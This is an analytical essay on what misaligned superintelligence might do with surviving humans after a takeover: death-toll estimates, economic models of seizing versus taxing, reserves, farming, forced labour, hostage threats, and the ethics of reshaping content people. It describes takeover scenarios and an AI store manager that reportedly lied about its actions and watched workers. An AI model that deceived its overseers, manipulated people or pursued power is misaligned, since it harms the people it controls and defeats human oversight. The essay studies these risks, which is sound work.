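John-Clark Levin expects a more polarised result than Greenblatt does. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

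Levin doesn't show how he gets from the first figures to the last. But the arithmetic works if takeovers make up the whole of the 29% and the 8%, and if the middle cases kill half of humanity on average:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89

On this reading, about 78% of takeovers end in extinction or something close to it, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 25% for extinction alone. Almost every takeover would kill people, so Levin's polarisation is mostly between futures with a takeover and futures without one.

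The gap comes mainly from how Levin expects people and AIs to act. He thinks people would fight desperately if an AI's factories began to boil the oceans, and would either stop the AI early or drive it to exterminate them. Greenblatt assumes the AI would have effectively all power by this stage, so it could move people into shelters even if they resisted. Levin's scenario seems more realistic than Greenblatt's while the AI is still struggling for control, but less realistic once it has won.

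Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they collapse. In a pandemic, for instance, hospitals keep deaths low, but deaths can soar once hospitals are overwhelmed. He compares a takeover to an airliner crash, since about half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board and few kill a middling share. Other disasters don't follow this pattern. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the survivors rebuilt.

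His best point is that an AI might not be rational. When today's systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona, and a superintelligence might do the same. An AI in that state wouldn't spare people just because doing so took few resources. But an AI that erratic might also find it harder to take over.

### Would an AI rule people instead of killing them?

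Greenblatt and Christiano ask whether an AI would use the small amount of resources needed to keep people alive. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues that a misaligned superintelligence could benefit from keeping people alive and productive, even if it gave no weight to their welfare. Kings and bandits have often had a similar incentive. They were much stronger than the people they robbed, but usually left them enough to go on producing.

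He imagines an AI that wants zinc, which people produce, and considers a series of cases, each worse for the people. If a government can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can flee to a rival, so it takes less to keep them. If they have nowhere to flee, the AI taxes them but doesn't take everything, as a sensible dictator would, because then they would stop producing. The worst outcome requires that people can neither punish nor escape the AI, and that the AI cares little about the future.

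The mathematics of the dictator case is simple. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, T what it gets from taxes each year, and s what it can still take each year after a seizure. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit that arrives next year. It is close to 1 for a patient AI. Taxing is better than seizing if

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the right-hand side is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, so any AI with a discount factor of at least 0.5 will tax. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because software has no natural lifespan.

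But the model assumes that the AI gets less from a ruined humanity than from a taxed one, and has no better use for the land and energy that people need. Suppose it could replace people with machines and get 8 a year from the same resources. Setting s to 8 makes the right-hand side 4 ÷ 2 = 2, but a discount factor can't exceed 1, so the AI does better to seize everything no matter how patient it is. A more patient AI has even more reason to do so, because it gives more weight to the later years, when machines would outproduce people.

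Thompson answers that people would keep a comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at every task, its time might be too valuable to spend producing zinc, so it would leave that work to people. This principle explains why a brilliant lawyer hires a typist. But as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. If a typist needs more food and space than her typing is worth, an employer who cares only about output won't support her. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have traded with Native Americans but often gained more by taking their land.

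Thompson's history therefore fits rulers who needed their subjects' labour much better than it fits settlers who wanted the land without the people. Rivalry between AIs might not protect people either, since they can flee from one AI to another only if another AI wants them. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because an AI that stopped to protect people might lose.

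Thompson also considers an AI with no lasting stake in humanity. He suggests that people could produce only what they need to live on until the AI pays them in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that a young AI could promise anything and ignore the promise once it was too strong to punish. Payment in advance avoids this problem because people needn't trust the AI to pay later, but they still need to make something it wants. Thompson suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to stop harming them, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

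His argument is most useful for the period after an AI has taken power but before machines can do everything people do. During that period, a careful AI would have good reason to keep its human workers alive, though not necessarily free. In the Hoover Institution's *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, the historian Matthew Lowenstein shows how such a period can end. Early railways increased the demand for horses, because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, though some people had feared that railways would make horses useless. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at more than 25 million around 1920. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the remaining work, and by 1970 there were about 3 million, many of them kept because people were fond of them.

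## How might surviving humans be confined, altered or used?

If misaligned AI systems took power and let some humans live, those humans would be in a similar position to horses after tractors replaced them. Some horses survived partly because people were fond of them, but their owners still decided where they lived and which of them bred. The surviving humans' lives would likewise depend on what the AI wanted them for. It might simply want humans to exist, or it might want to change them, get something it valued from them, put them to work, or hold them hostage. Nearly all of this is speculation, but there is a little evidence about work because AI systems have already begun to hire people.

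### Kept in a reserve, in comfort or on file

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the 12 possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in his book *Life 3.0*. In three of them, humans live under a superintelligence that holds the power.

- A "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.
- A "benevolent dictator" openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.
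- A "protector god" makes people as happy as it can but interferes only in ways that let them feel in control. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

The dictator and the protector would both have to value human happiness, so they are closer to a partial success of alignment than to a typical takeover, though they might still wrong the people they made content. The zookeeper would only have to want humans to exist, perhaps because it cares about them slightly or because someone would pay it to keep them.

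An AI that wants humans to exist might be as satisfied with a few thousand as with eight billion, and a few thousand would take up far less land. It would probably control births too. A population that grows by 1% a year becomes about 20,000 times larger in 1,000 years, so people kept on a fixed area of land would outgrow it unless they chose to have few children. Even an AI with no wish to change anyone might therefore decide who became a parent, and over many generations that would change what people were like.

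The main weakness of the reserve scenario is that a record of humanity might satisfy the AI just as well as living people would. This is roughly what happens in the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*. By late 2029, robots do almost all the work that matters. Leaders and managers go through the motions of their jobs, while other people live on a very generous income and enjoy extraordinary entertainment. People trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery. But the robot economy keeps growing until the only land left is where people live. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for "future study or revival".

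In this story, people live comfortably only while the AI is making sure it will win. The ending depends on the assumption that the AI cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. An AI that cared slightly more might leave people their land, since it could expand into space instead.

An archive would take the fewest resources of any way to preserve something of humanity, because data needs no food and hardly any room. It would also preserve the least, because a stored scan of a person presumably doesn't think or feel anything unless a machine runs it, and philosophers disagree about whether running it would bring back the same person. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that runs such scans because it doesn't want to spare much physical matter for humans. It leaves the digital people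 alone in a simulated world, and the first of them to master that world become its permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an example of how slight concern for humans could go wrong, not as a prediction.

### Altered to suit the AI's taste

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI covers the Earth with data centres and laboratories and engineers living, humanlike creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like offices all day, read about the AI's work and excitedly approve of everything.

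This is an example of the goal argument, on which an AI alters people because its goal refers to something they supply. In the scenario, an AI might develop such a goal after training teaches it to impress and flatter people to succeed at its tasks. If the habit became strong enough, the AI might come to want to impress for its own sake. It could then get more approval from creatures designed to give it than from humans, who sometimes object.

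For this to happen, the AI would have to want an oddly specific kind of approval. It would have to want more than a simple program that printed "well done", which would take fewer resources than an office full of creatures. It would also have to accept approval from something other than real humans, or it would need to keep real humans. Desires of that kind do exist. For example, many people want affection from something with a face and are happy to get it from a dog.

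In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the AI keeps humanity itself but alters it. It could change people directly. It could also let humanity develop but keep nudging that development towards the AI's own preferences, until the result was something people today would find horrible.

An AI could also ruin people's lives without altering them, by getting a single value wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. They don't think this would happen, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost certainly stop the AI before they had finished.

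It isn't obvious why an AI would edit humans when it could design a creature to its taste from scratch. Editing makes sense only if the AI cares that its creatures are human or descend from humans, much as someone might restore an old family house when it would be cheaper to build a new one. An AI that cared about this might also care what people thought of the changes, so it would have to care about humans in an unusual way to edit them against their will.

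The AI might change only people's opinions. In Tegmark's "descendants" scenario, as Conn summarises it, AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit. People come to see the AIs as worthy successors, much as parents take pride in a child who surpasses them. From outside, it would be hard to tell whether the AIs had manipulated people into this view or people had thought about their future and changed their own minds.

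### Farmed for something that humans produce

Some people hope that an AI would keep humans because of something we do well. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that liked simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying things. Elon Musk's company xAI has said it will make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that such an AI would also value humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of their supplement.

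They use the example of symmetry because it sounds less noble than truth or beauty. An AI that loved symmetry would have several ways to get more of it than by keeping humans, even though the left and right halves of our bodies roughly match and we make lots of wheels.

1. It would look for a better source. The atoms in a human body could form something far more symmetrical, and the materials in human cities could become factories that turn out symmetrical objects.
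2. If only humans would do, it would look for better humans. It could clone the most symmetrical person alive or engineer people who were more symmetrical still.
3. It would then keep them as cheaply as possible. Free people use space and resources that could support more symmetrical humans, so its humans would probably live in something like a farm.

In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep humans in pods to generate heat and electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares say this premise is wrong. A body can't give off more energy than it gets from its food, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

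Chickens illustrate the other two steps. Humans have no cheaper way to make eggs, so factory farms keep hens in miserable conditions. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster and meat chickens whose breasts can grow so large that the birds can't walk. Even farmers who know each of their cattle decide which ones mate. And cattle farming may not last, because several companies are trying to make beef without cows.

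Confining people could give an AI more of what it values for less energy. Suppose it values a certain kind of human conversation. To use invented numbers, a free person might supply one hour of it a day and use 100 units of energy, while a confined person supplies five hours and uses 20.

free: 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01 hours per unit of energy

confined: 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 hours per unit of energy

The AI gets 25 times as much conversation from the same energy if it locks people up.

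An AI would have a reason not to confine people if doing so ruined what it wanted from them. Prisoners may have little to talk about, and an AI that wanted sincere friendship couldn't get it from people it had bred to please. But an AI with such a specific preference would nearly care about people for their own sake, and Yudkowsky and Soares say we would survive in freedom only if an AI cared about us in that way.

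A better objection is that the argument depends on the AI always wanting more. Someone who wants two eggs for breakfast can keep a few hens and let them roam the garden. An AI that wanted a similarly modest amount of human conversation could get enough from free people. Nobody knows whether training would produce desires that can be satisfied.

The efficiency argument is a good reason not to rely on an AI's love of truth or beauty to protect us. But it gives us little reason to expect human farms, because for almost anything an AI might value, it would immediately find a better source than humans.

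### Put to work

In *AI 2027*, the AI needs human workers until it has enough robots. In 2028, America and China set up special zones for new factories, where huge salaries attract large numbers of people who have lost their jobs to AI. The AI instructs them in every detail of factory construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

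Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, explain why a stage like this is likely. They expect AI to master mental work before physical work, partly because there is more data on how people do it. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI almost at once, but building millions of robots takes years. In the meantime, an AI that watched each worker through cameras and microphones could give constant advice and coordinate whole industries. Their rough estimate of the gain in physical output is

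2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

which they round to about 10. They also warn that higher productivity might come at the cost of freedom.

Neither account requires force, because people do the work for pay. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, jokes that a scheming AI would persuade humans to build it power stations, data centres and chips while they believed it was serving them, and points out that humans are already doing this. That is poor evidence that any AI is exploiting anyone, since companies build data centres because they expect to make money from them.

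There is better evidence that AI systems can hire people. RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents can pay humans for tasks, opened in February 2026. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, including an offer of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. RentAHuman's own website lists more than 787,000 profiles.

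These numbers overstate the size of the market. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found only 303 active tasks in the site's public listings that February. The site advertised about 12,000, but that figure counted the places for workers in those tasks, and one task can have hundreds. Median pay was $25 per worker. About a third of the tasks came through channels meant for software, though humans can use those channels too.

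In May, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Almost half asked for physical action, and 31% asked workers to prove their identity. 72 listings labelled the requester an agent or bot, and 676 labelled the requester human. These labels aren't reliable, because in February Mehta and Deshkumar found the label "human" even on tasks that came through the software channels. So AI agents are probably hiring some people, but nobody knows how many.

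The clearest examples come from Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that an agent running a café in Sweden advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers. An agent called Luna hired two full-time workers at a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

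*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, August 2026) reported the first dismissal at the shop. According to *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026), the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Claude was slow to respond because the employee handbook had dropped out of its working memory. An AI-generated summary in *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (OECD, 2026) says that Luna, the AI store manager, also lied about its actions, watched employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

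These cases are good evidence that an AI can recruit, direct and dismiss people, and that people will work for it. But Andon Labs set up the businesses and put the agents in charge, so the cases aren't evidence that an AI would seek human labour for its own goals.

### How long would human labour be worth having?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects an AI that could do any remote job to be able to operate robots as well. He imagines a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour:

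$30,000 ÷ $30 = 1,000 hours

A robot that works day and night would pay for itself in about six weeks. But robots would be scarce at first, and Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the early boom.

The same robot also limits how long slavery would be profitable. If the robot lasts three years, or about 26,000 working hours, its purchase price comes to about $1.14 per hour of work, or $14 for 12 hours. Even a ruler who paid no wages would save money by replacing a person who worked 12 hours a day if that person's food, housing and guards cost more than $14 a day plus the robot's electricity and repairs. This threshold would fall as robots became cheaper or more skilful, while people would still need food.

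Defenders of human labour reply that people and AIs will never be perfect substitutes. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people can therefore specialise and trade with AIs, and that humans who own AI will spend some of their gains on things other humans make. After a takeover, people would no longer own the AIs, so one of the main sources of demand for their work would disappear.

Comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive worker can be worth trading with, might give an AI a reason to use human labour, but it doesn't guarantee that humans would be paid or treated fairly. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out that the principle doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. A comment in *Comparative advantage and AI* adds that it assumes each side could choose to be left alone, which a superintelligence might not allow. A commenter on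 *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that if humans could make something more cheaply than an AI could, the AI could probably force them to make it.

Stock mentions another use for humans, as insurance against a crisis. A fault that disabled every machine might leave people unharmed, and they could restart the machines if they were able to survive and make repairs without the machines' help. An AI might prefer to spread different kinds of backup robots across several planets instead. It would also have trouble making people both safe and useful, because people obedient enough never to rebel might show little initiative in an emergency.

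In another of Stock's scenarios, an AI that has grown tired of humans lets them serve it for 100 years, until robots can do everything and people have forgotten how to live without technology. It then switches itself off. Most people die within months, and the AI restarts with the machines almost undamaged. (Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios.) People that dependent on technology would be easy to get rid of but useless as insurance.

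### Held as hostages

An AI that held humans captive could threaten them with suffering worse than death to get what it wanted from someone who cared about them. The target might be a government that still controlled some weapons, a rival AI that valued human welfare, or even the aliens who would have paid to keep humans alive, since anyone willing to pay for people's safety can also be blackmailed. Stored brain scans could make this worse, because an AI could run as many copies of the scanned people as it liked.

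A threat is worth making if

chance that the target gives in × gain > chance that the target refuses × cost of carrying out the threat

Suppose the target has a 20% chance of giving in, and the AI would gain 100 units if it did. The expected gain is 20 units. Since there is an 80% chance that the target refuses, the threat is worth making if the AI would lose less than 25 units by carrying it out. The AI could avoid that loss by bluffing, but a target that expected a bluff would be less likely to give in, so the AI might sometimes carry out its threats to stay believable.

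Still, there are good reasons to think hostage-taking is unlikely. After a complete takeover, there would be nobody on Earth left to blackmail. During a struggle, threats would be useless against a target known never to give in, and an advanced AI might be able to prove that it had such a policy. Making a threat could also provoke an attack when a bargain could have benefited both sides. Hostage-taking therefore makes most sense in an unfinished conflict between several powers, at least one of which cares about humans and might give in. The possibility deserves attention mainly because the result could be worse than extinction.

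An AI could also threaten the captives themselves. The comment in *Comparative advantage and AI* describes a scenario where people have so little bargaining power that the best offer they get is a painless death if they don't fight back. This threat has a similar limit, because an AI that no longer feared resistance would have no reason to make it.

### Which of these uses could last?

| Use | What would probably end it |
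|---|---|
| Comfort that keeps people from resisting | The AI becomes sure that resistance would fail |
| Labour | Robots cost less than a person's upkeep |
| Insurance | The AI builds reliable backup machines |
| Hostages | The conflict ends, or the target refuses to give in |
| Farming | The AI finds a better source of what it values |
| A reserve | A record satisfies the AI just as well, or it wants the land more |
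| Edited humans or approving creatures | The AI's tastes change, or it finds something that suits them better |
| An archive | The AI decides that the data isn't worth storing |

An AI that kept humans as workers, insurance or hostages, or kept them comfortable so that they wouldn't resist, would probably do so only temporarily, because humans would be a means to some other goal. Human labour might last for years or decades, depending on how quickly robots improved. Farming humans would usually end too, or never begin, unless the AI valued something that only humans could supply.

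A reserve or a population of altered humans could last much longer, because the AI would want the humans themselves, or something close to them. But an AI that kept humans for its own satisfaction would have a lasting reason to control their numbers and change whatever it disliked about them. An archive could last longest, because leaving it alone would use almost none of the AI's resources.

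## Would it be wrong to reshape people who end up content?

If an AI changed people so that they liked their new lives, they wouldn't complain. Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to approve of it, but they would presumably say they were very happy.

Two invented cases help show what might make such a change wrong. Nora values her freedom until an AI operates on her brain and makes her love living in an enclosure she can't leave. Tom is a boy who enjoys hurting animals. For years his parents and teachers explain what the animals feel, praise him when he is gentle and stop him when he isn't, until cruelty disgusts him. Both are now glad they changed. Most people would say that the AI wronged Nora but nobody wronged Tom.

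Preferences alone can't explain why we judge Nora's and Tom's cases differently. Our verdicts would still differ if both had rated their new life at −100 beforehand and rated it at 100 now. Carroll and colleagues, who compared eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences change, likewise found that in their own examples they could make an AI's influence look desirable by changing the story without changing the mathematics.

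The table applies five possible standards to the two cases.

| Standard | Was it wrong to change Nora? | Was it wrong to change Tom? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Yes, she wanted to be free | Yes, he wanted to go on hurting animals |
| Later preferences | No, she is glad | No, he is glad |
| Preferences on informed reflection | Yes if the old Nora reflects, perhaps not if the new one does | Probably not, if understanding animals' pain would have changed his mind |
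| Objective goods | Yes, freedom is part of a good life | No, kindness is part of a good life |
| Legitimacy of the process | Yes, surgery gave her no reasons that she could reject | No, if his teachers relied mainly on reasons and example |

### Why not ask people afterwards?

Governments face a small version of this problem when they nudge people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards, given all the evidence and time to reflect without bias. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses a case that this test seems to get wrong. A man slightly prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is delighted, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it changed his values.

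Expecting to be glad afterwards can also be a bad reason for a choice that nobody else influenced. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, a woman has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She should obviously wait, even though she would love a child she conceived now and be glad she had them instead of a different one.

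The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a more fanciful example on Oxford University Press's blog. All your friends have become vampires, and they say it is wonderful but you can't understand until you try it. Their advice is sincere, but they are judging by preferences they acquired by becoming vampires. The Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021) raises the same question about social media, which people can judge by the preferences they had before or after becoming users.

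Paul concludes that nobody can rationally make such a choice in the ordinary way, by comparing how good each life would be for them. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, people don't know beforehand what the experience will be like, and it will change how they value things. Paul thinks a person can still choose rationally by deciding how much they value discovering what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. A review of her book *Transformative Experience* objects that someone could simply refuse to become a vampire because they think it deeply immoral. This seems right, and Nora likewise didn't need to know how it would feel to love captivity to have a good reason to refuse it.

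Asking people both before and after would have protected Nora, but it would also have preserved Tom's cruelty. People can also approve both times of a change that leaves them worse off by their own judgement. Pettigrew describes a man who slightly prefers having a child to remaining childless. If he has one, he will still prefer having the child, but he will value his life far less than before. He would approve both times, even though he would do better to remain childless.

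### How much should each version of a person count?

Pettigrew's solution is to value an outcome by a weighted average of how a person's past, present and future selves rate it. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes a person as a collective of these selves, with the present self making decisions for them all. The present self owes some weight to future selves because its decisions affect them, and sometimes to past selves because they made sacrifices for it.

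In his example of the reluctant parent, the man rates a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8. If he adopts, he will rate parenthood at 128. Suppose he gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. Then the totals are

adopt: (0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 128) = 38

remain childless: 12

so the nudge towards adoption is legitimate after all. For the man who would value his life less with a child, the same method gives 99 for parenthood and 120 for childlessness, which is the answer Pettigrew wants.

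The method has an awkward result when someone can choose how content the future self will be. Suppose Nora rates freedom at 12 and captivity at −100, and uses the same weights. The AI's operation passes her test beforehand if it makes her rate captivity at X, where

(0.75 × −100) + (0.25 × X) > 12

which is true whenever X is more than 348. If she gave her altered self a weight of only 0.01, X would have to exceed 11,100. An AI that could make people love captivity as intensely as it liked could therefore pass the test at any weight above zero.

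Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but loving captivity seems sad rather than immoral. He could reply that human feelings can't be that intense. He could also reply that his test is for nudges, which leave people free to choose otherwise, and not for brain surgery. The second reply is good, but it makes the surgery wrong because of its method, regardless of what the selves prefer.

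It is also hard to decide what the weights should be. Pettigrew admits that many people have never settled how much their future selves should count, so a government or an AI would have to guess. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that Pettigrew's theory of rational choice requires only that the weights add up to one. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one. Burri tests this suggestion on Fernanda, who wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that she will prefer to give the money to charity once she retires. Burri thinks the older Fernanda may deserve more weight because her values are morally better. The same reasoning would justify Tom's education, but only by relying on a moral standard that doesn't come from his own preferences.

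### When has someone merely adapted?

Philosophers and economists who study poverty know well that people can be content in bad circumstances. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes several accounts of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to such circumstances.

Jon Elster compares the process to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He doesn't do this on purpose. Wanting something he can't have is painful, so he stops wanting it. This could happen to people who spent years in an AI's reserve, but it doesn't describe Nora, because the AI removed her wish for freedom before she had time to feel frustrated. We also can't tell from Elster's account whether the change is bad for anyone. A man who gives up a hopeless ambition to play professional football may be much better off.

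Amartya Sen is more concerned with how the mechanism distorts measures of well-being. Someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can score well on a happiness survey if she has learned to enjoy small mercies. Sen therefore proposes looking at what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities. But someone has to decide which capabilities matter. If a community makes the list democratically, people with low expectations may leave off things they could have.

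Martha Nussbaum avoids that problem by providing a list herself. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she accepts that the list is controversial, since many women have not wanted some of the things on it. She answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that a government should make these things available and let people decide whether to use them. By that standard, Nora should have an unlocked door even if she never opens it. But an unlocked door is worth much less if the AI has made sure that she will never want to leave.

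Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions bad for her flourishing, and probably wouldn't have formed under good ones. Nora's love of captivity fits this definition well, and Tom's kindness doesn't. Khader also warns outsiders against diagnosing adaptive preferences too readily. They may blame a person's psychology when the problem is a lack of options, mistake a reasonable trade-off for resignation, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. For example, an old man who talks to a chatbot every evening may still want human company but be unable to go out because the last bus leaves at six.

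There is some evidence of adaptation. Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that, among those who could stay in full-time education at 16, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. David Clark reviewed research on poorer countries and found only limited evidence that adaptation is widespread. So contentment among badly treated people is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that anything has distorted their preferences.

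### Can welfare be measured if tastes change?

Economists usually measure how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer. *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (Harsanyi, 1953) addresses the problem that tastes change. Von Weizsäcker (2005) compares this problem to evaluating an economy with a measuring rod that changes along with the economy.

Harsanyi later argued that economists should use informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. This deals with someone who takes a harmful medicine because she believes it works, but not with Nora, who may now know every fact about her enclosure and love it anyway. Ng, in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences should have led him on to happiness. But if only happiness matters, and Nora is happier than before, the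 AI made her better off.

Von Weizsäcker's *Induced Preferences* shows that economists can still measure welfare if preferences are "adaptive" in a different sense from Elster's. Roughly, a change that people want beforehand must still look like an improvement once they are used to it. Then a series of changes, each of which people want at the time, can never bring them back to where they started, and a state counts as better than the starting point if such a series leads to it. The operation on Nora fails this test because she didn't want it. But suppose the AI had led her from freedom to captivity in a hundred small steps and she had welcomed each one. Captivity would then count as an improvement, even though Soares feared this kind of gradual change.

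In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve (2006) thinks such problems undermine the idea that welfare is getting what one prefers. People care about which preferences they have, and these higher preferences can change too. The old Nora wanted to be someone who loved freedom, but an AI that could make her love captivity could presumably also make her proud of loving it.

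### Is a contented pet free?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that people would be lucky if computers decided to keep them as pets. Republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) gives a reason to reject even that outcome. On Philip Pettit's account, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in your choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces them to take account of your interests as you see them. A kind master who never interferes still dominates his slave, because the slave does as he likes only while the master allows it.

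By this standard, a superintelligence that could do whatever it wanted with people would make them unfree, however well it treated them. Even if it consulted them before every decision, it could stop doing so whenever it liked. Laws can limit people without dominating them because citizens can challenge a government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to limit its power. Even an AI that happened never to want to harm people would dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To leave people free, it would have to be incapable of acting against their interests. Making its motives impossible to change might achieve that, but would be dangerous if its idea of their interests were slightly wrong.

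This explains why Nora's contentment doesn't settle the matter. It also explains how Tom's case differs, provided that courts and other adults can restrain his parents and that his parents are raising him to live without them. But the argument is about power, so it applies just as much to an AI that never changes anyone. One of Pettit's tests also works badly on people whom an AI has reshaped. He suggests that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Nora could pass this test with the AI because it has removed the fear that would have revealed its power.

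On the opposing view, what matters is how well lives go. A well-kept dog has regular meals, medical treatment and company, while a wolf may starve. Few people think the dog's life is bad because it can't dismiss its owner. On this view, dependence is bad mainly because owners can lose interest or die, and a reliably kind AI might be a safer keeper than any human.

Dogs also differ from Nora in that nobody overrode their wishes. Domestication changed which animals were born, so no wolf had to give up a life in the wild to become a dog. If an AI bred humans who loved enclosures from birth, those humans would have no earlier preferences to violate. Anyone who objected would have to appeal to objective goods or to the AI's power over those humans.

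Domestication has harmed animals, and not only on factory farms. Breeders have given some bulldogs faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. The welfare view is right that a kind keeper would be much better than a cruel one, and a happy life as a pet might well be better than extinction. But most people want to run their own lives as well as enjoy them. If an AI removed that wish, they would still lack independence even though they no longer missed it.

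### What would it mean to serve ants?

A superintelligence could avoid imposing its own idea of a good life if it served people strictly by their own standards. Conitzer tests this idea in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining humans who serve ants. He writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans, assuming in each that they do exactly what the arrangement requires.

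In the simplest arrangement, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. When a disease destroys whole colonies, the humans keep building bridges, because ants have no concept of infection and never asked for a cure. Giving the humans more freedom to pursue rewards makes things worse. They enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm the animals and release them beside the colonies, and nobody could explain this to the ants.

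Conitzer then tries restricting what the humans may do. If they may only give the ants information, they can point out food but can't explain a fungus. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug. If they may do anything except alter the anthill, which is sacred, they colonise the galaxy to protect the ants on Earth. The ants can never join them, because living in space would require a slightly different anthill.

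In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. After much controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. This is an extreme application of the standard of informed reflection. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

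Preserving people exactly as they are also has drawbacks. An AI that refused to go beyond our present concepts might leave us with the equivalent of the fungus. But an AI that asked what we would want if we understood what it understands would be consulting imaginary people who might have little in common with us.

Conitzer suggests that the answer depends largely on whether moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong, is true. If there are such facts, a superintelligence may be more likely than we are to discover them, though we might not like what it found. The analogy also assumes that the AI would be as far above us in intelligence as we are above ants. People can ask questions and learn new ideas, so an AI only somewhat cleverer than us could explain many of its proposals and let us refuse.

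### What follows for assessing AI's influence

Satisfaction surveys can't show whether an AI has wronged people by changing them, because Nora and Tom would give identical answers. Measuring harm instead doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still have to decide what counts as harm. If they count users who regret following an AI's advice, they are judging by later preferences. If they test whether a chatbot exploited someone's biases, they are judging whether the process was legitimate. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a value judgement is authentically the user's own, which is close to asking what the user would endorse on reflection. Researchers who test how well people work without AI assume that the skill is worth keeping.

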